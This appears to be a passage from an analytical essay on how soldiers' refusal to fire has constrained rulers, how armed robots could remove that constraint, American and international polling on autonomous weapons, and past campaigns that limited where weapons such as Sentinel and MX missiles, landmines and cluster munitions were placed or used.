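Iran's rulers had learned from their own revolution how dangerous soldiers' refusal could be. In 1978 and early 1979, many of the Shah's conscripts deserted, and he lost power for good when his generals declared the army neutral. The new rulers founded the Revolutionary Guards within months and chose recruits for their religious and political loyalty. By 2026, the regular army still relied on conscripts, but the rulers could leave it largely out of the crackdown.

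These cases also differ in how long refusal had to last. In Beijing it protected the protesters for two weeks, long enough for the government to find other troops. In Seoul the soldiers' reluctance had to last only until the lawmakers had voted. Refusal is most useful where a parliament or court can end the crisis quickly.

### Which soldiers refuse

Conscripts are probably harder to use against their own society than volunteers, because they come from every part of it and expect to go home. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent, with the volunteers of a Foreign Legion parachute regiment in the lead. Conscripts in Algeria heard President Charles de Gaulle's appeal to the country on their transistor radios, and many refused to follow officers who had joined the plot. The coup collapsed within a week. But Cairo in 2013 shows that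 conscripts will also fire, at least on people they have learned to fear.

Troops from elsewhere are generally safer for a ruler than local troops. On 18 March 1871, French soldiers sent to remove cannon from the Paris district of Montmartre mixed with the crowd and refused to fire on it. Adolphe Thiers, the head of the government, withdrew the army to Versailles. He kept the remaining soldiers away from Parisians, added prisoners of war released by Germany, and in May sent the rebuilt army to retake the city, where it killed thousands of people. The Chinese leadership did much the same in 1989.

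Choosing soldiers by ethnicity is even more reliable. Theodore McLauchlin argued in *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) that a ruler who favours one group keeps its soldiers loyal, because they expect to suffer if he falls. The policy also makes soldiers from other groups more likely to leave, so it works as long as the favoured group is large enough to do the fighting. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy excludes most Shia citizens from its security forces and recruits Sunnis from abroad. In 2011 it crushed a largely Shia protest movement without significant defections.

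Splitting the security forces into rival units can make them more likely to defect. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* explains that the effect depends on why the forces are split. According to Dworschak's 2020 study, units that a ruler sets up to watch one another are more likely to defect because they have grievances and are hard to supervise, while units that specialise in different security tasks are less likely to defect.

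The type of protest also affects what soldiers do. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make forces more likely to avoid their duties, criticise the government or withdraw their support. Soldiers more often desert or change sides during violent campaigns. This may explain why Stephan and Chenoweth, who counted all these acts together, found no clear link between peaceful methods and defection. A soldier who stays in the barracks may help citizens more than one who joins the rebels. Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017) warns that a partial defection can lead to civil war, as it did in Libya and Syria.

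In Syria, the government survived mass desertion for 13 years. Bashar al-Assad sent troops against protesters in March 2011, and by that summer deserters were forming the Free Syrian Army. The International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated that the government's army shrank from about 220,000 soldiers to 110,000 by 2013, through casualties as well as desertion. Assad kept much of the rest in barracks and fought with the units he trusted most, such as the Republican Guard and the Fourth Armoured Division. Members of his Alawite minority dominated both. Local militias, Lebanon's Hezbollah and other Iranian-backed groups fought alongside them, and the Russian air force joined in September 2015.

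Assad's soldiers finally deserted him in 2024. When rebels attacked Aleppo that November, Hezbollah was weak after a war with Israel, Russia was busy in Ukraine, and the underpaid Syrian army hardly fought. Assad fled on 8 December, 11 days after the offensive began. By then the war had killed roughly half a million people. Assad's need for willing soldiers eventually limited his rule, but it had not protected the people he attacked in 2011.

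### The American argument over unlawful orders

American soldiers must obey lawful orders, and military law presumes that an order is lawful. A soldier who refuses an order he believes is unlawful risks conviction at a court-martial if the judge disagrees. He has a clear duty to refuse only when the order is obviously criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video reminding troops that they could and must refuse illegal orders. They did not name a particular order. By then, President Donald Trump had sent troops to several American cities and ordered lethal strikes on boats that his administration said were carrying drugs. He called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death".

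The administration then tried to punish the six. The Defense Department opened an inquiry into one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain who could still fall under military law. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him and began a process that could have lowered his retired rank and pension, and Kelly sued. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers. Two days later a federal judge blocked the action against Kelly, finding that it probably violated his right to free speech. The government said it would appeal.

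The courts protected a senator who had lawyers and a national audience. A young soldier would have much less protection and would have seen that even repeating the law could lead to an investigation. Hegseth had also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, which made it riskier for military lawyers to tell commanders that an order was illegal.

American soldiers do seem to know that they must disobey illegal orders. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso of the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty troops in June 2025, and four in five said they understood this duty. Only 9% said they would obey any order. But it is easier to endorse the principle in a survey than to apply it to an actual order. Thousands of troops carried out domestic deployments in 2025 while their legality was still being disputed in court, and no whole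 unit is known to have refused. Guarding a federal building is much less extreme than arresting Congress, so the deployments do not contradict Davidson's view that American soldiers would be very unlikely to help overturn the constitution. They do suggest that refusal protects citizens mainly against flagrantly illegal orders, and that a careful leader could achieve a lot without giving one.

### Mass armies and the vote

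Von Knebel's review suggests that rulers who needed large armies had to give ordinary men the vote. If so, soldiers may also have protected citizens more gradually.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compiled the size of the armed forces of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railways made the mass army possible by letting states move and supply huge numbers of men. The French Revolution did not bring a lasting increase in the share of people under arms, contrary to a common belief. In the late twentieth century, missiles and precision-guided bombs made large armies less useful again. The data show that technology affects how many soldiers a state wants, but they do not show whether the state gives those soldiers political rights in return.

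*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, 2008) gives a reason why soldiers' refusal might have protected citizens. Officers can force a conscript to serve but cannot easily make him fight hard. A ruling elite could promise to share its wealth after a victory, but it would then have a strong incentive to break the promise. Giving soldiers the vote makes the promise believable, because they can vote for the redistribution.

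Suppose the elite promises a soldier 40 after a victory. Fighting hard raises the chance of victory by 20 percentage points, but for him it is as bad as losing 5. If he trusts the promise, he expects to gain 0.2 × 40 = 8 from fighting hard, so he does. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance that the elite will pay, his expected gain drops to 4, so he doesn't. Giving him the vote restores his confidence that he will be paid. In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, elites extend the vote when the foreign threat is moderate. They don't need to offer anything when the threat is slight, and when it is severe and lasting, soldiers can trust a promise of money alone because the elite will go on needing them.

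Some history supports the theory. Britain's reform of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war. After Sweden introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners linked the vote to military service, and Parliament approved votes for nearly all men within the decade. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was still drafting men of that age for Vietnam.

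The exceptions are large, though. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814 but gave the rich far more voting power than the poor until 1918. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most Black Southerners could not vote until the 1960s. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history and no free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when the country was at peace and women did not serve as soldiers.

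Other explanations fit some of these cases better. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014) that European governments between 1820 and 1938 were more likely to widen the vote after revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which suggests that they feared revolution at home. Political parties also extended the vote when they thought the new voters would support them. War could have led to wider voting rights in either of these ways, since it brings down governments and encourages revolutions. The need for soldiers was probably one of several causes, and it may have affected when men got the vote more than whether they ever did.

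The period after mass armies disappeared is more relevant to robots. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and Germany suspended conscription in 2011. None of them took the vote away from the people it no longer needed as soldiers, so universal suffrage can evidently survive for decades without a mass army. But all three countries still depended on volunteers who could refuse, and on everyone else's work and taxes. Their experience therefore cannot show what would happen if a government needed neither.

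### How much protection citizens would lose

The data on uprisings allow a rough estimate. If 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeed, and 52% of those successes involve defections, then about 25% of all nonviolent campaigns succeed without them. If the campaigns that succeeded with defections had failed instead, the success rate would have dropped by about half. The same proportional drop would reduce the success rate since 2010 from 34% to about 16%.

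The real loss could be smaller, because some of these governments were falling anyway and the soldiers only joined the winners. It could also be larger. Some campaigns succeeded without defections because the ruler suspected that his troops would refuse and never gave the order, as may have happened in Leipzig. A ruler with robots would not have had that reason to hold back.

The loss would also vary greatly between countries. Iran's rulers already have forces that fire when ordered to, so robots would add less to their power than to the power of a president whose soldiers are loyal to a constitution. South Koreans had much more to lose in December 2024. If Yoon had commanded machines that broke down doors on his instruction, the lawmakers might not have finished voting.

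But soldiers offer little protection against a leader who takes power gradually. In his interview with Filan, Davidson describes how Venezuela went from a long-established democracy to an authoritarian state as its leaders filled the courts and legislature with supporters. For most of that process, the leaders did not need anyone to storm the parliament, so soldiers seldom faced an order they would clearly have had to refuse.

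## What the public says about military robots

In polls since 2013, more Americans have opposed weapons that kill without human approval than have supported them. For the placement-limit scenario to happen, voters would have to object to something different, the presence of armed robots in their own country, and object strongly enough to base their vote on it.

### Polls from the spring of 2026

In late February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Several polls on military AI followed within a month.

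The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 American adults online on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. On AI-controlled weapons, 21% wanted the country to develop and deploy them, 49% favoured research without deployment, and 13% opposed even research.

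Morning Consult also surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 72% supported a rule requiring a human operator's approval before an AI-powered military system can take a life, and 13% opposed it. When asked whether an AI weapon may ever choose by itself to kill someone in war, 57% said no and 29% said yes. So at least 16% said AI weapons could sometimes decide alone but did not oppose a rule against it. The second question may have confused some people because it called for a yes or a no but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Others probably had no settled view.

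Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Adults born after 1996 opposed it by 69% to 24%, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%.

Democrats and Republicans no longer agreed when a pollster named a politician. For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters on 8–12 March to read a description of the dispute between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and choose a side. Overall, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth. Democrats chose Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans chose Hegseth by 62% to 14%. The question was partly about whether a company may set conditions for the military, so a Republican could side with Hegseth and still want a human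 to approve each shot. But voters would also associate any real law on military robots with particular politicians.

Few people were following the subject closely. Only 12% of ITIF's respondents had heard "a lot" about the dispute. In September, after the United States had used AI to choose targets in a war with Iran, a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov found that 8% had heard a lot about it. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports that figure, though the other shares it gives add up to more than 100%. People do worry about AI in general. In an October poll described in Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

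However, human control would not stop a leader whose operators are loyal to him. If 20,000 loyal operators ran a million robots, a human could approve every shot, and the force would satisfy the rule that 72% of ARI's respondents supported. That rule protects people from a machine's mistakes, but protecting them from the person giving the orders would take another limit, such as one on where the robots may be.

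### Has opposition grown?

In 2013, Charli Carpenter ran the first well-known poll on autonomous weapons, surveying 1,000 Americans through YouGov. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter?*, 55% opposed the weapons, nearly 40% strongly, and 53% supported the new campaign to ban them. To check whether the frightening name explained the result, she randomly used either "killer robots" or "fully autonomous weapons" in the questions, and found opposition with both. Her *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons?* (2013) adds that active-duty troops were the most opposed, at 73%, even though the weapons might have kept them out of danger.

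The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants these weapons banned, then paid for international polls. Ipsos surveyed 26 countries in December 2018 and found 61% opposed to the weapons and 22% in favour, according to Human Rights Watch (2019), which coordinated the campaign. A YouGov poll in ten EU countries in October 2019, cited in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), found that 73% wanted their government to work towards an international ban.

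American results have moved up and down without a clear trend.

| Year | Subject of the question | Americans opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Fully autonomous weapons (Carpenter) | 55% |
| 2018 | Using lethal autonomous weapons in war (Ipsos) | 52% |
| 2025 | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons (Gallup) | 48% |
| 2026 | Letting AI weapons decide alone to kill in war (ARI) | 57% |

The questions differ enough to account for most of these changes. Opposing the development of a weapon goes further than wanting a human to decide when it kills, so the 48% and the 57% could reflect the same public opinion. At most, the table shows that 13 years of drone warfare and rapid progress in AI have not made Americans clearly more or less hostile to autonomous weapons.

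### How opposition gives way

In ordinary polls, people judge a weapon without being told what it is for. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) tested how much this mattered with two survey experiments on Americans. He gave randomly chosen groups different information and compared their answers. People were more willing for the United States to develop autonomous weapons after reading that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops.

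He later put it more strongly in a talk. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already deploying the technology.

Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz's scenarios included only reasons to like the weapons. The criticism is fair, because a group that read about a robot firing into a crowd, or about a president who controlled thousands of them, might have become more opposed. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that her survey had been the starting point for his own. His experiments show that opposition can fall, but not how it would change in a real campaign, in which voters would hear both sides.

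Gallup estimated the effect of rivals more recently, in a survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported and 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries. When respondents were asked to suppose that other nations had built them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that the share who strongly supported the weapons roughly doubled to 25%. Gallup compared answers to two questions, not randomly chosen groups, so some of the 14-point rise could come from respondents taking the second question as a hint that a different answer was reasonable. If the Ukrainian account of Russia's drones at Zaporizhzhia is right, the second question is now closer to the actual situation than the first.

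Three researchers in Prague, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, have studied accuracy and responsibility. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022), they described to American respondents a military strike that killed civilians and varied how autonomous the weapon was. Respondents approved of the strike less and thought it less ethical when the weapon was more autonomous. They blamed the human commanders and operators about as much in every version. Other American surveys have found that people blame the operator less as the machine does more, so it is unclear whether a leader could avoid responsibility by blaming robots.

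In a later experiment, the same researchers compared autonomous weapons with human-operated ones. Americans generally preferred the human-operated weapon, but many changed their minds if the autonomous one was less likely to hit the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's *Unveiling Public Perceptions of "Killer Robots"!* reports that mentioning who would be responsible for mistakes, or the indignity of being killed by a machine, had little effect. The researchers told respondents the hypothetical weapon's error rate, whereas real voters would hear an army's claims about accuracy and might not believe them.

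A robot that often shoots the wrong person would provoke strong opposition, but no sensible government would rely on it to control a city. Once robots could reliably tell a rioter from a bystander, they would be more useful to a tyrant, and the public would have lost one of its main reasons to reject them. Campaigners who rely on public opposition would therefore have to win before robots became that accurate.

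Some opponents would probably not change their minds. In a later Ipsos survey for the campaign, which Sobotta (2026) summarises in lecture slides, 66% of opponents said that letting machines kill crosses a moral line, 53% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% feared technical failures. If about 61% of people opposed the weapons, those with a moral objection made up about 40% of everyone surveyed. This probably overstates the firm opposition, since people can name a moral reason in a survey and drop it when their own side needs the weapon, but the group would still be large enough for a politician to court.

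### Voters want to spare their own soldiers

Governments have long found it harder to keep public support for a war as their own soldiers die in it. In the 1970s the political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time the number of American casualties rose tenfold. At that rate, a war that went from 100 casualties to 10,000 would lose about 30 points of support. If robots kept the number at 100, the government would avoid that drop in support. The rule is rough, because later researchers have found that people tolerate casualties better when they expect to win.

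In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke describe a series of survey experiments in which Americans judged possible military missions. People accepted the use of force more readily when drones could carry it out without risk to American soldiers. Walsh and Schulzke call the effects "important but nuanced", and people also cared about whether a mission would succeed and whether it would kill civilians. Respondents judged short descriptions of missions abroad, mostly limited ones, so the results are weaker evidence about attitudes to a long war or to force used at home.

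Although a placement limit would leave robots free to replace soldiers at the front, casualty aversion could still weaken the pressure for one.

First, it would help the robot force grow. A government that promised fewer dead soldiers could persuade voters to pay for hundreds of thousands of robots, and would still have them when the foreign war ended. It would also remove one of the main reasons ordinary families pay attention to the army. Parents with a son in the infantry want to know where the government is sending him and why. They may not ask the same about a machine, so fewer voters might notice when the army brought some of its robots home.

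A mayor could say that using an armed robot at a violent protest would spare the lives of police officers or National Guard members. The same argument persuaded people to accept robots in war, but nobody knows whether voters would find it as convincing when the people facing the robot were their neighbours. They could easily sympathise with the crowd instead, especially if it was peaceful.

### China and other countries

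*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey. In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries, to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

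The autonomous defence system came last in all nine countries, but in eight of them people were, on average, slightly more for it than against it. Only the United Kingdom's average rating, 3.89, was below the middle of the scale. Jungherr and colleagues point out that they described a defensive weapon and that an offensive one would probably have been less popular. The description also identified the targets as hostile soldiers ("enemy units"), which nobody could assume in a city.

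Objecting in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions hardly affected people's views of military AI as a whole, but it did lower support for the autonomous system, with a standardised effect of −0.17. Seeing AI as good for society raised support, with an effect of 0.74. More surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. They may have reasoned that if a technology is dangerous, their own country needs to have it. If so, campaigners who stress how powerful military robots are could unintentionally persuade some voters to want more of them.

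Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries. Chinese respondents may hesitate to criticise their army in a survey, but this can't explain the similar result in Taiwan, a democracy that fears a Chinese invasion. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, so opinions varied far more within countries than between them.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also worked with Anja Dahlmann on an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, which varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk had a similar effect in all four countries, while the type of enemy made no significant difference. Overall support was highest in China,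 although 60% of Chinese respondents had opposed the weapons in the 2018 Ipsos survey. Chinese opinion may have changed since then, or the difference may come from the questions and the samples, but either way Chinese citizens cannot vote out a government that ignores them.

### Robots at home

All of these surveys ask about war. Evidence about use at home has to come from questions on other technologies and on human troops.

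In a 2012 Monmouth University poll about surveillance drones inside the United States, 80% of respondents supported using them for search and rescue, 67% for tracking down runaway criminals, and 64% for controlling illegal immigration at the border, but only 23% for issuing speeding tickets. People accepted drones they expected to watch somebody else but objected to ones that might watch them. The drones were unarmed and the poll is old, but the pattern suggests that a leader who wanted to introduce armed robots would do best to start at the border.

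In November 2025, the Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025) found that a majority of Americans also approved of deploying troops along the southern border. A law that banned robots in cities but allowed them at the border would probably be much easier to pass than a nationwide ban. Such a law would also leave a robot force within reach of San Diego and El Paso.

People are more suspicious when the government's target is the public. In ARI's poll, 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to track Americans' communications and movements continuously, and 24% said it should. Only 27% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the federal government not to abuse AI surveillance. People might trust the government even less with armed robots, because they can shoot people. But a robot on a street corner can also make people feel safe, as police officers do, which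 secret monitoring doesn't.

Views on the president's use of the military depend a great deal on who holds office. In a survey of 1,000 Americans in spring 2026, the Institute for Global Affairs' *The New View on American Defense* found that 55% thought President Trump used the military too much. The share was 90% among Democrats and 17% among Republicans. The institute has also asked for several years whether the president should need Congress's approval for military action abroad. Among Republicans with an opinion, 79% said yes in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency, 50% in October 2025 and 32% in 2026. The question's wording changed somewhat over the period, but hardly enough to explain a fall of 47 points.

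This supports the idea that parties want limits on a president they don't control. It also shows that a party's voters can quickly lose interest in those limits once their own candidate wins.

A survey experiment could measure much of what is missing. Researchers might ask, "Should the president be allowed to station armed robots in American cities without the approval of Congress?" One third of respondents would see that version, and the others would read about the Mexican border or a foreign battlefield instead of American cities. The researchers would also randomly name a president from the respondent's own party or the other one, and tell half the sample that each robot would replace a soldier or police officer who might otherwise die. With 3,000 respondents, a difference of more than about four percentage points between two of the places would be unlikely to arise by chance.

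A follow-up should ask whether people would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked who refused to restrict the robots. Without that question, 70% opposition could mean no more than the large majorities for human control do now. The scenario would look much stronger if most of a president's own voters still opposed robots in cities after reading that the robots would save police officers' lives.

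## How far public pressure has restricted weapons

People have campaigned both to keep weapons out of particular places and to ban certain weapons everywhere. A limit on where armed robots can be placed would be more like the campaigns about particular places, because those left the army free to keep the weapon somewhere else.

### Nuclear missiles near American cities

In September 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles to defend against a small Chinese missile attack. The Army planned 480 long-range interceptors, called Spartans, and 192 short-range Sprints, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. A Spartan could fly about 400 miles, so its base could be far from the city it protected. But in November the Army named the first ten areas it would survey, and eight were near large cities. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter from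 a book about scientists who advise the public, says the only reason to build there was to keep the option of a much bigger defence against Soviet missiles.

In Seattle, the Army chose an old base inside the city for a missile site, though the mayor wanted to turn the base into a park. Near Chicago, physicists from the Argonne National Laboratory told journalists about the plan, and on 15 November 1968 residents woke to two-inch headlines about missile sites in the western suburbs. At a meeting in Westchester, where the Army was considering the town dump, all but about 25 of the nearly 400 people raised their hands against the site. A woman collecting signatures said she and her neighbours would rather have the dump. Marchers elsewhere shouted "No bombs in the backyard!", according to Time's *Shelving the Safeguard*.

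The Army gave way one site at a time. Nine days after the Westchester meeting it announced that it would build near Libertyville, a more conservative suburb north of Chicago. It also moved the Seattle site to nearby Bainbridge Island, where residents also objected. In February 1969 the Defense Department stopped all construction and land purchases. On 14 March the new president, Richard Nixon, renamed the system Safeguard and put its first two sites beside missile fields in North Dakota and Montana.

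The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Sentinel-Safeguard* (1973) attributes Sentinel's replacement by Safeguard to both opposition and changes in the threat. Nixon said he was moving the sites because even a much larger system could not protect the cities adequately. The Army's history describes a shift from defending cities to defending the missiles that would be used to retaliate, while the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, considers the two systems' missions essentially the same. If so, the main change was the location of the sites.

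The timing is better evidence that protest mattered. The Army moved the Chicago and Seattle sites in December 1968, before Nixon took office, so his review cannot explain the move. Daniel Fink, one of the two Pentagon officials who decided to build near cities, later said he would have accepted more distant sites if he had foreseen the outcry.

Residents could support the weapon and still object to its location. Senator Henry Jackson, for years one of the strongest supporters of missile defence, helped persuade the Army to leave the Seattle base. Similarly, a politician could vote for military robots and still keep them out of his own state.

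However, the government lost little by moving the sites, because Spartans could do their job from far away. An army that wanted robots for a foreign war could make a similar concession, but a leader who wanted them to control a city could not. Sentinel's opponents also had plenty of warning, because the Army had to survey land and invite bids before building, whereas robots could arrive by lorry with little notice.

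The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 later made a limit of this kind binding. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union each to defend only its capital and one missile field, and in 1974 they agreed to defend only one of the two. The United States chose its missile field in North Dakota, but closed the base there within months of completing it. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. The two governments had signed it mainly to restrain the arms race, though protest may have helped by making Congress reluctant to pay for missile defenses. In August 1969, the Safeguard anti-missile system had survived in the Senate only through the vice-president's casting vote.

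### MX in Utah and Nevada

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to hide 200 MX missiles, each with ten nuclear warheads, in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. The Air Force would build 4,600 shelters, or 23 for each missile, and secretly move the missiles between them. To be sure of destroying one missile, the Soviet Union would have to hit all 23 shelters.

The plan needed thousands of miles of new roads and a great deal of water in a very dry region. Ranchers, environmental groups and the Western Shoshone, who claimed much of the land, opposed it. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon church, to which most people in Utah belonged, urged the government not to base the missiles there. Ronald Reagan, who had taken office that January, cancelled the shelters in October.

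Reagan had other reasons. He had criticised Carter's plan during the election campaign, it would have cost tens of billions of dollars, and some of his advisers thought the Soviet Union could overcome it by building more warheads. Utah and Nevada also had about 1% of the American population but four of the 100 senators. One of them, Paul Laxalt of Nevada, was among Reagan's closest political allies, and both he and Senator Jake Garn of Utah wanted the missile but not the shelters.

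The United States still built the MX and put 50 of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming, where they stayed until 2005. As with Sentinel, local opposition did more to change where the weapon was based than to stop it.

### The Euromissiles and the neutron bomb

The protests in Western Europe were far larger but didn't prevent deployment. In December 1979 NATO decided to station 572 American nuclear missiles in five countries from 1983, unless talks with the Soviet Union about its new SS-20 missiles made this unnecessary. About 300,000 people demonstrated against the plan in Bonn in October 1981. Two years later, more than a million West Germans protested in a single month, and about half a million people marched in The Hague. The West German parliament approved the deployment in November 1983 anyway, and the first missiles arrived within days.

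Voters had a chance to change their governments. Polls showed that most West Germans opposed the missiles, but in March 1983 voters kept Chancellor Helmut Kohl, who supported them. In June, British voters gave Margaret Thatcher a large majority over a Labour Party that had promised to refuse the missiles. Many people cared more about the economy, and Labour had split. Even if most voters opposed armed robots, they could likewise elect a government that supported them.

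Dutch protesters gained more by delaying the decision. Their government put it off until November 1985, when it agreed to take 48 cruise missiles. None had arrived by December 1987, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries then destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to the treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives them much of the credit. Others argue that NATO forced the Soviet Union to bargain by going ahead with the deployment, or that Gorbachev agreed to the treaty because he needed to cut military spending. The protests were clearly not enough by themselves, since they peaked four years before the treaty, when Soviet leaders were refusing to give up their own missiles.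 The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it.

Protest had more immediate success against the neutron bomb. In June 1977 the Washington Post revealed American plans for a nuclear warhead that would kill mainly through radiation and cause less blast damage than other nuclear weapons. Critics called it a bomb that killed people and spared buildings, and more than a million people signed a Dutch petition against it. President Carter wanted West European governments to say publicly that they would accept the warheads. They hesitated, and he postponed production in April 1978.

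Carter himself also disliked the weapon, and the Soviet government ran a propaganda campaign against it. The protests did not prevent the weapon, as Reagan ordered production in 1981. But the United States stored the warheads at home, never deployed them in the protesters' countries, and retired them in the early 1990s.

### Lasers, mines and cluster munitions

The ban on blinding lasers is the best example of a weapon being restricted before it was widely used. In 1995 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which states decide by consensus, agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for the ban, and the Pentagon dropped its objections shortly before the agreement. Armies gave up very little, since they can still shoot enemy soldiers and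 use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily.

Anti-personnel mines had already injured huge numbers of civilians when the International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992. The campaign could show governments and the public what mines did to farmers and children. Several retired American generals said the army could manage without mines. When talks under the CCW produced only modest restrictions in 1996, Canada invited governments to sign a complete ban outside the CCW, which no country could block alone. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, did not get it, and refused to sign. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997.

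Cluster munitions scatter smaller bomblets, many of which fail to explode and can kill people decades later. Israel's heavy use of them in Lebanon in 2006 drew attention to the problem, and Norway led negotiations outside the CCW that produced a ban in 2008. The treaty has 112 parties, and another 12 countries have signed but not ratified it, according to Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron*. The United States, Russia, China and India have not joined.

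The laser ban succeeded without visible victims and in negotiations that a single country could block, so a campaign can win without the two advantages campaigners often cite to explain these successes. Low military value helped the campaign against lasers and, to a lesser extent, the one against mines. Both bans are therefore weaker evidence of public power, since armies find it easier to give up a weapon they hardly need. Cluster munitions were more useful, and the countries with the largest armies mostly kept them.

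Even so, the bans have affected the countries that joined. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. According to Vanguardia's summary of the Cluster Munition Coalition's annual report, 42 countries have destroyed all the cluster munitions they declared, a total of 1.49 million. At least five countries used cluster munitions in 2025 and 2026, and none had joined the treaty banning them. Some members might never have used them anyway, so the treaty's effect is hard to measure.

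### Countries that have left the treaties

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, Finland followed on 10 January 2026, and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which borders each of them. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the mine treaty.

Ukraine says it has suspended the mine treaty while it is at war. According to Global Rift, legal experts, the UN and Canada all say that members are not allowed to do this. Under the treaty's withdrawal clause, a country that withdraws during a war remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine has nevertheless used new mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped from drones, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

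The mine treaty still has about 162 parties, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since 2025. But Poland, one of two former members planning large new stocks, wants 14.7 million anti-personnel mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the total that the treaty's members have destroyed.

Finland, which has withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines, plans to buy a million of them. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that humanitarian organisations and some lawmakers opposed the withdrawal and failed to stop it. Finland had destroyed its old mines after joining the treaty in 2012, and many of its defence partners cannot sell it new ones because they are still members. It hopes to start production at home by 2028. So Finland abandoned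 the ban when it faced a serious threat, but having joined it left the country without mines for at least a year or two after withdrawal.

The cluster munitions treaty is also under pressure. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that these weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87% of them civilians. Iran has since used them against Israel. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but it has since agreed to produce them for the United States under a three-year contract.

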